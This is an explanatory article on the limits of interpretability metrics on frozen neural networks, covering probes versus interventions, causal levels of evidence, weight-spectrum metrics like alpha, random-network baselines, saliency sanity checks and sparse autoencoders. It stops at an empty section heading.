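# What interpretability metrics on frozen models can and cannot show without retraining

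## What does measuring a frozen model involve, and what could the result mean?

Interpretability research tries to explain how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers often take a trained network, compute a number from its internal workings, and treat that number as evidence about how the network does its job. Such a number is an interpretability metric, and a network whose weights stay fixed during the study is a frozen model. One common metric is how accurately a simple classifier can recover information such as the sentiment of a sentence from a language model's internal state. Another is how much a model's accuracy falls when a researcher switches off one of its components.

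Such measurements are needed because, in the words of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Examining the finished model is an obvious way to find out what it learned, but the resulting measurements are harder to interpret. A high score may reflect how the network works, or it may reflect a correlation that plays no part in the output, a quirk of the measuring method, or something left over from training.

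### Weights, activations and freezing

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The input, such as an image or text, is converted into a list of numbers that passes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant), and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer. Without the constant, a layer computes h = f(Wv), where v is the list of incoming numbers, W is the table of weights, f is the fixed function, and h is the list of activations. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Activations change with the input, but every forward pass uses the same weights.

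Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds the model an example and computes the error between its output and the desired one. For every weight, the program then works out whether a slight increase or decrease would have reduced that error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. The program stops after thousands or millions of these steps.

Freezing a model means that these steps do not resume. The researcher can still feed in any input, record any activation, and overwrite activations in the middle of a forward pass, but none of this changes the weights. Those weights come from one training run, with one random start, one dataset and one objective, so a frozen model does not directly show what a different run would have produced.

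### Three kinds of metric

Researchers can compute some metrics, such as the overall size of a layer's weights, from the weights alone, without running any inputs. More elaborate versions try to attach meanings to parts of the network. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by splitting its weight matrices into component directions and linking these to concepts without any dataset. WeightLens, a method from *Circuit Insights* (2025), interprets features from learned weights, and its developers report that it matches or beats existing methods on features that do not depend on context. The same paper adds a second method to capture how activations arise from interactions between components. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares working from weights alone to reading a program rather than observing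 a computation. Just as a program can contain instructions that no realistic input triggers, the weights may contain structure that the model never uses in practice.

To compute an activation metric, a researcher runs a set of inputs through the model, records the activations and calculates a statistic from them. The best-known tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the recorded activations. The result depends on the inputs used. For example, a unit that responds only to dogs in a collection of pet photographs may also respond to carpets in a broader collection.

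Interventions change part of the model's computation while it runs. Ablation removes a part's contribution, often by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces an activation on one input with the activation from another input, and the researcher measures the change in output. Both methods require choosing what to substitute for the original value and which output to measure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put this dependence on measurement choices before all their other principles.

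*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats observation as a way to generate hypotheses about which signals contribute to a behaviour, and intervention as a way to test them. This division is reasonable, but problems arise when someone reports a hypothesis as if it were a test result.

### Four claims, and a network small enough to check

What researchers usually want to know is a network's functional organisation, meaning which parts do which work in producing its outputs. A metric can bear on this by supporting one of four claims, and it helps to keep them apart:

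- Information is readable if someone can predict it from the activations, whether or not the network does anything with it.
- A part, or a piece of information, is used if changing it alters this model's output.
- A part is necessary at test time if the trained model, left otherwise unchanged, fails without it.
- A structure is necessary for learning if training does not produce the ability without it.

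A network with three hidden units is enough to distinguish all four. It is trained to output x, which is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. After training, the hidden units a, b and c each equal x. Their output weights are 1, 1 and 0, so the network computes a + b + 0c and outputs +1 if the sum is zero or more and −1 if it is below zero. In the unaltered network, the sum is 2x and every output is correct. The margin, which is the distance between the sum and zero on the correct side, is 2.

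| Change to the network | Sum | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2x | 2 | 100% |
| Set c to 0 | 2x | 2 | 100% |
| Set a to 0 | x | 1 | 100% |
| Patch a from the opposite input | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Set a and b to 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Set a and b to 0, then retrain the output weights | wx, with w above 0 | w | 100% |

A probe recovers x perfectly from each of a, b and c. No probe could rank the three units, because their recorded activations are identical. But c's weight is 0, so setting c to any value would leave the output unchanged. The zero weight is equivalent to a missing projection in a brain. *Use and usability* (2026) explains that information in one brain area, however neatly formatted, plays no role in behaviour if no projections make it available to other parts of the system.

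*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the general point as a proposition. There exist a representation φ, a state M of the world, a readout R and a classifier f such that R recovers M from φ, while P(f | do(M = m₁)) = P(f | do(M = m₂)) for all values of M. Here do(M = m) means forcing M to take the value m. M can thus be recovered from φ even though it has no effect on the classifier's output. The three-unit network is a subtler case, because its answer flips when x is forced to change but not when c is. A claim that a network uses some information therefore has to specify where in the network that information is used.

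Removing a leaves accuracy at 100% but halves the margin from 2 to 1, so whether a researcher finds an effect depends on which of the two they measure. Patching a with its value from the opposite input cancels b exactly, and accuracy drops to 50%. This shows that the network uses a, although the most obvious experiment, deleting a and counting errors, would miss it. Neither a nor b is necessary on its own at test time, but the network needs at least one of them. With both set to zero, the sum is always 0, so the network answers +1 to every input and is right half the time.

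Suppose we now keep a and b at zero and retrain the output weights. Unit c still equals x. Under the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−xs)), where s is the sum, the slope with respect to c's weight at the starting point is −1/2 on both inputs. The first training step therefore makes that weight positive, and any positive weight restores 100% accuracy. So a and b were necessary at test time but not for learning to read out x. This doesn't show that the hidden layer could learn x without them, because c came to equal x in a training run where a and b were present. Showing that would require training without them from the start. The outcome would be clear in a network this small but an open question in a large one.

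Hu and colleagues describe a comparable gap between sudden and lasting damage in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying the region causes deficits that later fade. Their explanation is that sudden silencing throws the downstream circuits off balance, so the loss of song overstates what the region itself contributes. Removing part of a frozen model is always like the sudden silencing, because the model's weights cannot adjust to the missing part.

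Knowing which parts a system uses and which it needs does not fully explain how it is functionally organised. Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from its causal role, which is the operation it performs, and both of these from the way roles depend on one another. They illustrate this dependence with an experiment on the motor cortex of mice, where activity in both hemispheres predicts an upcoming movement. When researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, the activity pattern recovered quickly. When they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Either hemisphere could maintain the plan and help restore it in the other, which silencing only one could not have shown. The same reasoning applies to the small network, where removing a alone and then a and b together shows that the two are interchangeable, while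 c plays no part in the output.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy. The lowest level, association, covers patterns in observed data. The second, intervention, covers the effects of deliberate changes. The highest, the counterfactual, covers what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself justify a claim at the next level up.

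The running example is refusal, when a language model declines to answer a harmful request. Let h stand for the activations at some layer and y for whether the model refuses. If p(y | h) differs from p(y), the activations at that layer help predict refusal. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might influence both the activations and the answer. At the second level, the researcher overwrites the activations with a chosen value h′ and compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference shows that changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would persist under new attempts to trick the model. To pose a counterfactual question, the researcher takes one harmful request that the model complied with and asks which change in activations would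 have made it refuse.

Association is enough to show that information is readable from a model, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Necessity at test time is harder to classify. Joshi and colleagues treat it as counterfactual, meaning that the output for a given input would have been different without the part. An ablation study typically reports an average over many inputs, which can differ from the effect on a single input even in the three-unit network. Removing a and b lowers average accuracy to 50%, but it changes the output only when x is −1, and the network still correctly answers +1 whenever x is +1. An intervention is therefore enough to show that the model as a whole fails at its task under a stated ablation, but a claim that a part was necessary for a particular answer has to be checked on that answer.

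Pearl's recipe for that check has three steps, which Joshi and colleagues illustrate with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The first is to infer from the observed run whatever hidden factors produced it. The second is to change the target, here by giving layer 5 the activations it has for a sentence about the Colosseum. The third is to compute the new output with the hidden factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step and lacks the causal model that the other two require.

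For claims about raw activations, a frozen network seems to be its own causal model, because its calculation is deterministic once any random sampling of words is fixed, and every activation can be read directly rather than inferred. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. A claim about a concept such as honesty also requires someone to decide which activations make up the concept and what should stay constant while it changes, and rerunning the network cannot settle either matter.

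Even at the right level, evidence may fit several explanations equally well. Joshi and colleagues call such a set of indistinguishable explanations an equivalence class. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Recording activations alone cannot distinguish units a and c, but intervening can. No intervention on the output would separate a from b, because the network treats them identically, so a claim to have found "the" unit that carries x would have no basis.

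These operations on a frozen model cannot show whether something was necessary for learning. Testing that requires changing the training run. As Leavitt and Morcos (2020) explain in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, deleting a neuron from a trained network shows the effect of losing it in a network that was trained with it, not whether the network had to learn it in the first place. They therefore intervened on the training objective. This also provides interventional evidence, but about the learning process rather than the trained model.

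Claims in interpretability papers are often worded more strongly than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the level of evidence each method provided with the level the wording implied. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% implied a higher level than the method provided. This figure is uncertain because a language model made the main classification under human oversight, and seven language models that repeated it agreed only moderately. The scheme also counts "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use it to mean only "readable from". Reclassifying the 12 claims whose gap rested only on such conventions lowers the share to 47.0%. The study measured wording, so it gives no reason to think that half of the findings are wrong, but it means that readers cannot infer the type of evidence from the verb.

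### When a metric is valid

A metric can give nearly the same number each time, with a small margin of error, and still measure the wrong thing. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies the usual distinction to tests of AI systems between reliability, which is stability across repeated measurements, and validity, which is whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. A metric's validity therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. Probe accuracy on unit c is 100% on every run, but it is a valid measure only of whether x can be read from c, not of whether the network uses c.

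A model's answers can be consistent but often wrong, as a test that didn't involve activations shows. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), models had to name the direction of symbols on eye charts. On charts where every symbol pointed the same way, Google's Gemini in its fast mode gave one consistent direction 96% of the time, but its accuracy was 43.0%. It was the least accurate of the models, yet screening for consistency alone would have passed it.

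Checks on interpretability metrics have the same limit. Autointerpretability scores, for example, rate how well an automatically written description of a feature matches the feature's behaviour. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) proposes repeating such an evaluation while varying one factor, such as the random draw of examples, and computing the intraclass correlation, which measures how well the scores agree across repeats. A value below 0.50 indicates poor reliability. Passing the check is a minimum condition, "not a guarantee of validity".

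A more demanding test is to change what the metric is supposed to track and check whether the score changes. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) did this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with metrics that grade verbal explanations of single neurons. They made massive changes to the concept labels, and many commonly used metrics gave the same score as before. If a score stays the same when the concept changes, it cannot be measuring how well the neuron fits the concept.

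Sometimes the data make it impossible to tell two interpretations of a measurement apart. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons drives the choice of the masculine article in Spanish. On this data, the neuron's activation fits "doctor" and "male" equally well, and measuring it more precisely would not help. Only sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors can show whether the model infers gender from profession. Lee and colleagues therefore treat reproducibility and falsifiability as different standards, and they rate probing as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable.

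Leavitt and Morcos set a similar standard for hypotheses. "If feature-selective neurons matter, we should find some" is a poor hypothesis because such neurons could exist without mattering. A better one predicts how much damage ablating a neuron selective for curves should cause, on which images, and what should happen instead if the network relies on combinations of neurons. The three-unit network provides this sort of test for any proposed measure of use. The measure should be zero for c, and equal and above zero for a and b. Probe accuracy fails because it is perfect for all three units. The drop in accuracy after deleting one unit fails because it is zero for all three. The loss of margin passes because it is 1 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c.

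## Can the weights alone show how well a model works?

A metric computed from weights needs no data, so it appeals to people who have downloaded a model without its training set or a suitable test. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) wanted to help such users tell well-trained models from poorly trained ones using only the weight matrices. Their main metric, alpha (α), comes from the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, which Martin and Mahoney set out in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Several later methods rely on α, but a recent set of experiments casts doubt on whether it measures quality at all.

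### From a weight matrix to alpha

A layer's weight matrix W stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. The eigenvalues of WᵀW, written λ, are the squares of these stretching factors, so a layer with 512 inputs has 512 eigenvalues. Martin and colleagues plot them as a histogram and fit a power law to its upper part:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α), for λ between λ_min and λ_max

Here ρ(λ) is the density of eigenvalues at λ. WeightWatcher, the open-source tool that computes α, sets the cutoff λ_min to the value that gives the closest fit. A small α means a heavy tail, in which a fair number of eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. If the power law continued indefinitely, the share of tail eigenvalues above ten times λ_min would be 10^(1−α), or one in ten when α is 2 and one in a thousand when α is 4.

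Before training, the weights are independent random numbers and the eigenvalues form a compact hump. Training correlates the weights, which pushes some eigenvalues into a tail. The theory predicts that a smaller α reflects correlations over more "size scales" and therefore a better model. Martin and colleagues concede that size scales are less well defined for images and text than for the physical systems the idea came from.

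The metric α is the exponent of a power law fitted to the tail of the eigenvalue distribution of a layer's weight correlation matrix. Martin and Mahoney expect α to be between 2 and 4 in well-trained layers, and they read values far above 6 as a sign of under-training or a poor fit. By the usual rule of thumb, values from 2 to 6 are good and values below 2 indicate overfitting. In *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), they examined nearly 10,000 layer matrices from more than 50 pretrained architectures. α was between 2 and 4 in 70–80% of cases and below 2, or overfitted by that rule, in another 10–20%.

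### Correlations with accuracy

Martin and colleagues compared several metrics with the published test accuracies of 34 image classifiers from four families. Most of the correlations they emphasise are for weighted alpha, which is α log λ_max averaged over layers, rather than for α itself. In the largest family, 19 residual networks, weighted alpha accounted for 89% of the variation in accuracy. The Frobenius norm, based on the sum of the eigenvalues, accounted for 81%, and the spectral norm, based on the largest eigenvalue, for 74%. In a family of six VGG networks, the spectral norm accounted for 98% and weighted alpha for 92%. Plain average α predicts trends in accuracy less well, and they recommend it for spotting poorly trained models instead.

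Martin and colleagues' comparison of two OpenAI language models shows that α and weighted alpha can disagree. GPT2-small has the same architecture as the original GPT but was trained on more and better text. Its weighted alpha should therefore be lower, but it was 9.62 against GPT's 7.01. They attributed this to unusually small norms in some of GPT's layers, and argued that α alone still ranked the models correctly because GPT had more layers with very large α values. This is plausible, but they chose which part of the metric to trust when they already knew which model was better.

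A network's weights can carry information about its accuracy. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) studied 120,000 convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. Its predictors ranked networks by accuracy with an R² above 0.98, where 1 is perfect, even when they used simple statistics of the weights. Such relationships may not hold if the training method changes. In *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025), mild changes to the optimiser or training settings altered the qualitative predictions of several norms while accuracy stayed stable.

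Other researchers have used α to decide how much of each layer to remove from a large language model, which learning rate to give each layer, and when to stop training. *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) turned variants of weighted alpha into a regulariser, a term in the training objective that rewards a chosen property. In a TWIML AI interview, *Grokking, Generalization Collapse, and the Dynamics of Training Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Martin discussed using WeightWatcher to detect underfitting, a delayed jump in generalisation and a later collapse. *SETOL* (2025), a later theory behind WeightWatcher, links layer quality to 1/α. A pruning method can work well even if its explanation is wrong, so practical success supports using α as a signal but doesn't show that α measures quality.

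### Rescaling the layers

Some weight metrics fail a test that needs no experiment. Consider a two-layer network that computes W₂ ReLU(W₁x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For any positive b, ReLU(bz) = b ReLU(z). Multiplying the first layer by b and dividing the second by b therefore gives

(1/b)W₂ ReLU(bW₁x) = (1/b)W₂ · b ReLU(W₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x).

The output is the same for every input, but each eigenvalue of the first layer is now b² times as large. Anyone can make that layer's spectral or Frobenius norm as large or small as they like by choosing b. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, use this to reject all norm-based metrics, including weighted alpha, as measures of a layer's quality.

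They add that averaging over both layers leads to the same conclusion, but this is not true of every average. Martin and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the norms. Rescaling does not change that average, because it raises the first layer's log squared norm by 2 log b and lowers the second's by the same amount. It does change the average of weighted alpha, by (α₁ − α₂) log b, which can take any value depending on b unless the two exponents are equal. Weighted alpha, which gave many of the strongest correlations, is therefore open to the objection even when averaged.

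Plain α escapes because it depends only on ratios between eigenvalues. Apart from an added constant of 1, the standard estimate is

n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min),

where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. If the eigenvalues are 4, 2 and 1 and b is 10, they become 400, 200 and 100. Every ratio is unchanged, and so is α.

The strategy comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), who used the same symmetry in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to build equivalent networks with arbitrarily sharper minima. This challenged many researchers' belief that a trained network generalises well if it sits in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely increase the error. Later work, such as *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), tried to repair the metric. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points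 out that other rescalings, such as neuron-by-neuron rescaling, can still change flatness metrics.

Rescaling individual neurons also changes α, even when the network still computes the same function, so α is not a property of the function alone. Suppose a layer has two ReLU units whose incoming weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both eigenvalues are 1. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the eigenvalues become 100 and 1. This changes their ratio and therefore α. How much α would change in a large trained network depends on the network's weights.

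It is also easy to break a network without changing some of its weight metrics. Shuffling the rows of W without adjusting the next layer to match sends each unit's activation to the wrong place, which usually ruins the network. But WᵀW stays the same, and so does every metric based on its eigenvalues.

| Change to the weights | Function | Layer's norm | Layer's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply one layer by b, divide the next by b | Same | Changes | Same |
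| Rescale units by different factors, adjust the next layer | Same | Changes | Can change |
| Shuffle one layer's rows, leave the next alone | Changes | Same | Same |

A defender of α can answer that ordinary training does not produce networks with shuffled layers. Testing α in practice therefore requires trained networks.

### Replacing trained layers with random ones

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested how much a trained network depends on what each layer learned. They reset one layer to its initial values or replaced its values with new random numbers. Resetting some layers did no harm, and later papers call these layers robust. Resetting a critical layer reduced performance to chance. A layer could change a lot during training without being critical. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) describes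 how the later layers of image classifiers in these experiments tended to move far from their initial values, but the networks still worked when those layers were reset.

Mason-Williams and colleagues used the same operations to test α. They trained 100 networks, each with six layers of weights, to recognise the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. The networks averaged 96.8% accuracy, and the average α was in the good range for every layer. They then reset or randomised one layer at a time, left the other five alone, and measured α and accuracy again.

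| Layer | Average α after training | Accuracy lost after reset (points) | Accuracy lost after randomising (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 86.8 |

Many networks kept almost all their accuracy after a reset even though the reset layer's α was far outside the good range. Randomising any layer reduced accuracy to chance, yet a noticeable share of these networks still had α around 5 in the randomised layer. An earlier workshop paper, *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2025), gave the rank correlation between α and accuracy for each layer. It ranged from −0.21 to 0.13 and averaged −0.05, on a scale where −1 or 1 would be a perfect relationship.

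This near-zero correlation is only limited evidence against α, because every altered layer in the comparison is random. The initial and fresh values come from the same distribution, so even a perfect detector of training could not tell them apart from a single matrix. They differ only in their fit with the other layers, which adjusted to the initial values during training. The experiment therefore shows a limit of every metric that examines one layer's weights in isolation, because a layer's contribution depends on the layers around it.

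Mason-Williams and colleagues recommend metrics that use data instead. One of these counts how often a unit is active in the altered layer but not in the original, or the reverse, and its average correlation with accuracy was −0.78. But it requires the original trained layer for comparison, while α is computed from the altered matrix alone.

The larger models gave similar results. Initial weights were unavailable for most of them, so Mason-Williams and colleagues randomised each layer ten times. The average rank correlation between α and accuracy was 0.006 for ResNet34 and −0.036 for ViT, both image classifiers, and −0.038 for the language model GPT-2. These correlations have the same weakness as the MNIST result because they also compare random layers with one another. Randomising one of ViT's attention input layers lowered accuracy only from 79.1% to an average of 77.8%, although the layer's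 α averaged 18. For Pythia-1B, a language model with public initial weights, resetting the equivalent layers reduced accuracy from 47.7% to 42.2%, and none of the reset layers had α between 2 and 6.

The better evidence against α is that models keep working with a reset layer whose α is bad. One could argue that a bad α is correct for such a layer, since it is untrained. The data partly support this argument, because α separates trained from untrained layers fairly well in this setting. Of 10,000 untrained layers with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, only 16.6% had α in the good range of 2 to 6, and the median was 9.0. The trained layers of that size averaged 4.1 to 4.2. If α varied independently from layer to layer, all four layers of that size in an untrained network would fall in the good range about once in 1,300 cases.

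Martin and colleagues also recognized that an accurate model can have poorly trained layers. In a ResNet20 with 91.45% accuracy, they found two layers with α far above 6 and concluded that at least those two were under-trained. On this reading, α describes what happened to a layer during training. It doesn't establish how well the model works, because a network can have an untrained layer and lose little performance.

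Resetting a layer also changes what the network computes, at least slightly. In the most favourable case, layer 4, the altered network agreed with the original on 96.8% of test images. A 1.4-point loss of accuracy raises the error rate by nearly half, from about 3.2% to 4.6%, so a defender could say that α correctly reflects a worse network. The size of the change in α is harder to defend, because resetting layer 1 lowered accuracy by 40 points and α did not distinguish that layer from the robust ones. Martin and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to these experiments.

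### Training with alpha held fixed

Mason-Williams and colleagues also changed the training, because resetting layers cannot show whether a network needs a good α to learn. Any weight matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V set directions and Σ holds the stretching factors, which alone determine α. The researchers chose Σ to give every layer an α of 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20, froze Σ, and trained only U and V on MNIST. They report no statistically meaningful difference in accuracy between the groups.

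All the groups reached about 90% accuracy, against 97% for normally trained networks, so they made roughly three times as many errors. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute this to the strong constraint that frozen stretching factors impose. The result shows that a network can reach 90% without a good α, and that having one gave no advantage under this constraint. It remains unclear whether recovering the other seven points requires changing Σ.

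In a further experiment, all the stretching factors started at 1. Training only the directions gave 95.5% accuracy with α near 100,000, while training only the stretching factors gave 37.2% with α at 10.2. Training everything gave the best result, 97.5%, with an average α of 34.5. By the usual rule, this last network is badly under-trained, although nobody had damaged it or frozen any part of it. Its α did fall during training, from 249 after one pass through the data, as the theory predicts. But the level of α was a poor guide for comparing networks trained in different ways.

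The starting weights explain part of this. When Mason-Williams and colleagues varied α at the start of training, networks that began with a higher α tended to finish with a higher one. They suggest that most published models fall between 2 and 6 partly because people use similar starting weights and optimisers. Martin and colleagues warn that the fit is imprecise for large α, so a figure such as 34.5 shows little more than that α is large. It is also uncertain whether the eigenvalues follow a power law. Other distributions fit those of the 100 MNIST networks better, and most comparisons on the larger models were inconclusive.

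### What invariance can establish

Let F(θ) be the function that a network with weights θ computes, and let M(θ) be a metric. Suppose a change g to the weights changes the metric but not the function, so that M(g(θ)) ≠ M(θ) while F(g(θ)) = F(θ). Accuracy on any fixed test depends only on F, so M cannot measure accuracy in all networks. One exact counterexample is enough to prove this, and rescaling neuron by neuron provides one for α.

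Despite the counterexample, M may still predict accuracy among the networks that ordinary training produces, since these may never include g(θ). Researchers have to recheck any correlation between M and accuracy whenever they change the starting weights, optimiser or architecture. Passing an invariance test does not make a metric valid, since a metric that gave every network a score of 5 would pass every such test.

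A metric meant to describe functional organisation should change under some edits that preserve the network's function. In the three-unit network from the previous section, the output weights of a, b and c were 1, 1 and 0. Changing them to 2, 0 and 0 leaves the sum at 2x, but the network no longer uses b, so a measure of use should change. The measure should stay the same when a's incoming weights are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight is divided by 10, because this changes only the scale on which a carries x. The loss of margin after deleting a unit meets both requirements. Starting from the original network, rescaling a leaves this loss at 1 for a, while changing the output weights makes it 2 for a and 0 for b.

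## Would the metric score as well on a random network?

In 2009, the neuroscientists Bennett, Miller and Wolford put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise give about 50 false positives.

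Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods can find seemingly meaningful patterns in networks that have learned nothing. They replaced all the weights in BERT, a language model, with random numbers and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. Several of the main directions in which the activations varied correlated with the sentiment of the sentence at p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

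The salmon is a good comparison for the correlations, which came from testing many directions in many layers. It is a weaker one for the probe, because a dead salmon doesn't respond to photographs at all, whereas different words produce different activations even in a random network. A probe can learn that the activations produced by "awful" tend to go with negative reviews. Its accuracy may therefore hold up on more data, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything about sentiment.

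Bayes' rule shows why. Let s be the score a researcher observed:

odds of learning after seeing s = odds before × P(s | learned) / P(s | not learned)

Scoring a random network estimates the denominator of that fraction. If a network that learned nothing would score just as high, the fraction is about 1 and the score doesn't change the odds. Comparing the score with guessing doesn't estimate the denominator, because an untrained network can do much better than guessing.

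Méloux and colleagues turn this into a significance test. The researcher computes the score T on the trained network, randomises the weights B times, and applies the same method to each random network:

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

The test used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048, and a trained layer had to beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level. In sentiment probes of trained BERT, every layer beat guessing by a wide margin but none passed the test, though later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. Failing is weak evidence that a layer learned nothing, since a single random network that scores high by chance can make a layer fail.

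In another test, they probed Pythia-160M, a small language model, for the coordinates of places. For comparison, they randomised the main layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each word or word fragment (token) at the input. The embeddings alone predicted location better than guessing, and the trained model clearly beat the random versions only in its final layers. This comparison tested what training the main layers adds, and testing the effect of training the whole model would have required randomising the embeddings too.

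### Saliency maps

Researchers had used random baselines on image classifiers years earlier. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's prediction. The simplest version shows the gradient ∂S/∂x, how much the score S for the predicted class changes when each pixel changes slightly. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, which makes the maps look cleaner.

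In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the layers of trained classifiers one after another, starting at the output, and recomputed the saliency maps at each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images. Plain gradient maps and those from GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network.

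For some methods, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. One such method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. For example, an image with pixel values 0, 0, 1 and 1 and gradients of 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.4 gives the map 0, 0, 0.3, −0.4. After randomisation, the gradients might be −0.1, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.2, giving 0, 0, −0.5, 0.2. Both maps highlight the last two pixels because the first two pixel values are zero. If we ignore the signs, the rank correlation between the maps is 0.78, even though both nonzero values changed sign. In a large image, about half the signs would agree by chance. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that the correlation stayed high with absolute values and fell to about zero without them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some metrics could distinguish the networks when the maps looked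 very similar.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result also depends on the task. In MNIST, each image contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random network could both highlight it. They designed tasks where the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST images and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. In another, they joined two photographs and trained a network to label only the one from a chosen group of classes. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

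These examples refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model, but they don't show that its maps are informative on the ordinary tasks where it failed. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that passing the test may be too weak a requirement to choose between methods, since plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both pass on the new tasks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

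The same question now applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular tool for studying language models. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis is that this happens because the model represents more features than it has units, with each feature having its own direction in activation space and only a few features active at once.

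An SAE tries to recover these directions. It takes an activation vector x and computes a long list of numbers z, most of them zero. It then rebuilds x from them:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each entry of z is a latent, and d_j is the direction that latent j contributes. The standard training objective is to minimise the average of

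‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|).

The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second rewards using few latents. Some designs directly limit how many latents are used. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect scores:

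- **Explained variance** is 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖². It is 0 if the SAE always outputs the average activation and 1 if it copies perfectly.
- **Interpretability** uses two language model calls. The first describes a latent from texts that activate it, and the second uses the description to predict which other texts do.
- **Sparse probing** measures how well one latent, or a few, can predict a concept such as sentiment.
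- **Causal editing** swaps latents between words. For example, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still states that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving the others alone.

### SAEs trained on random language models

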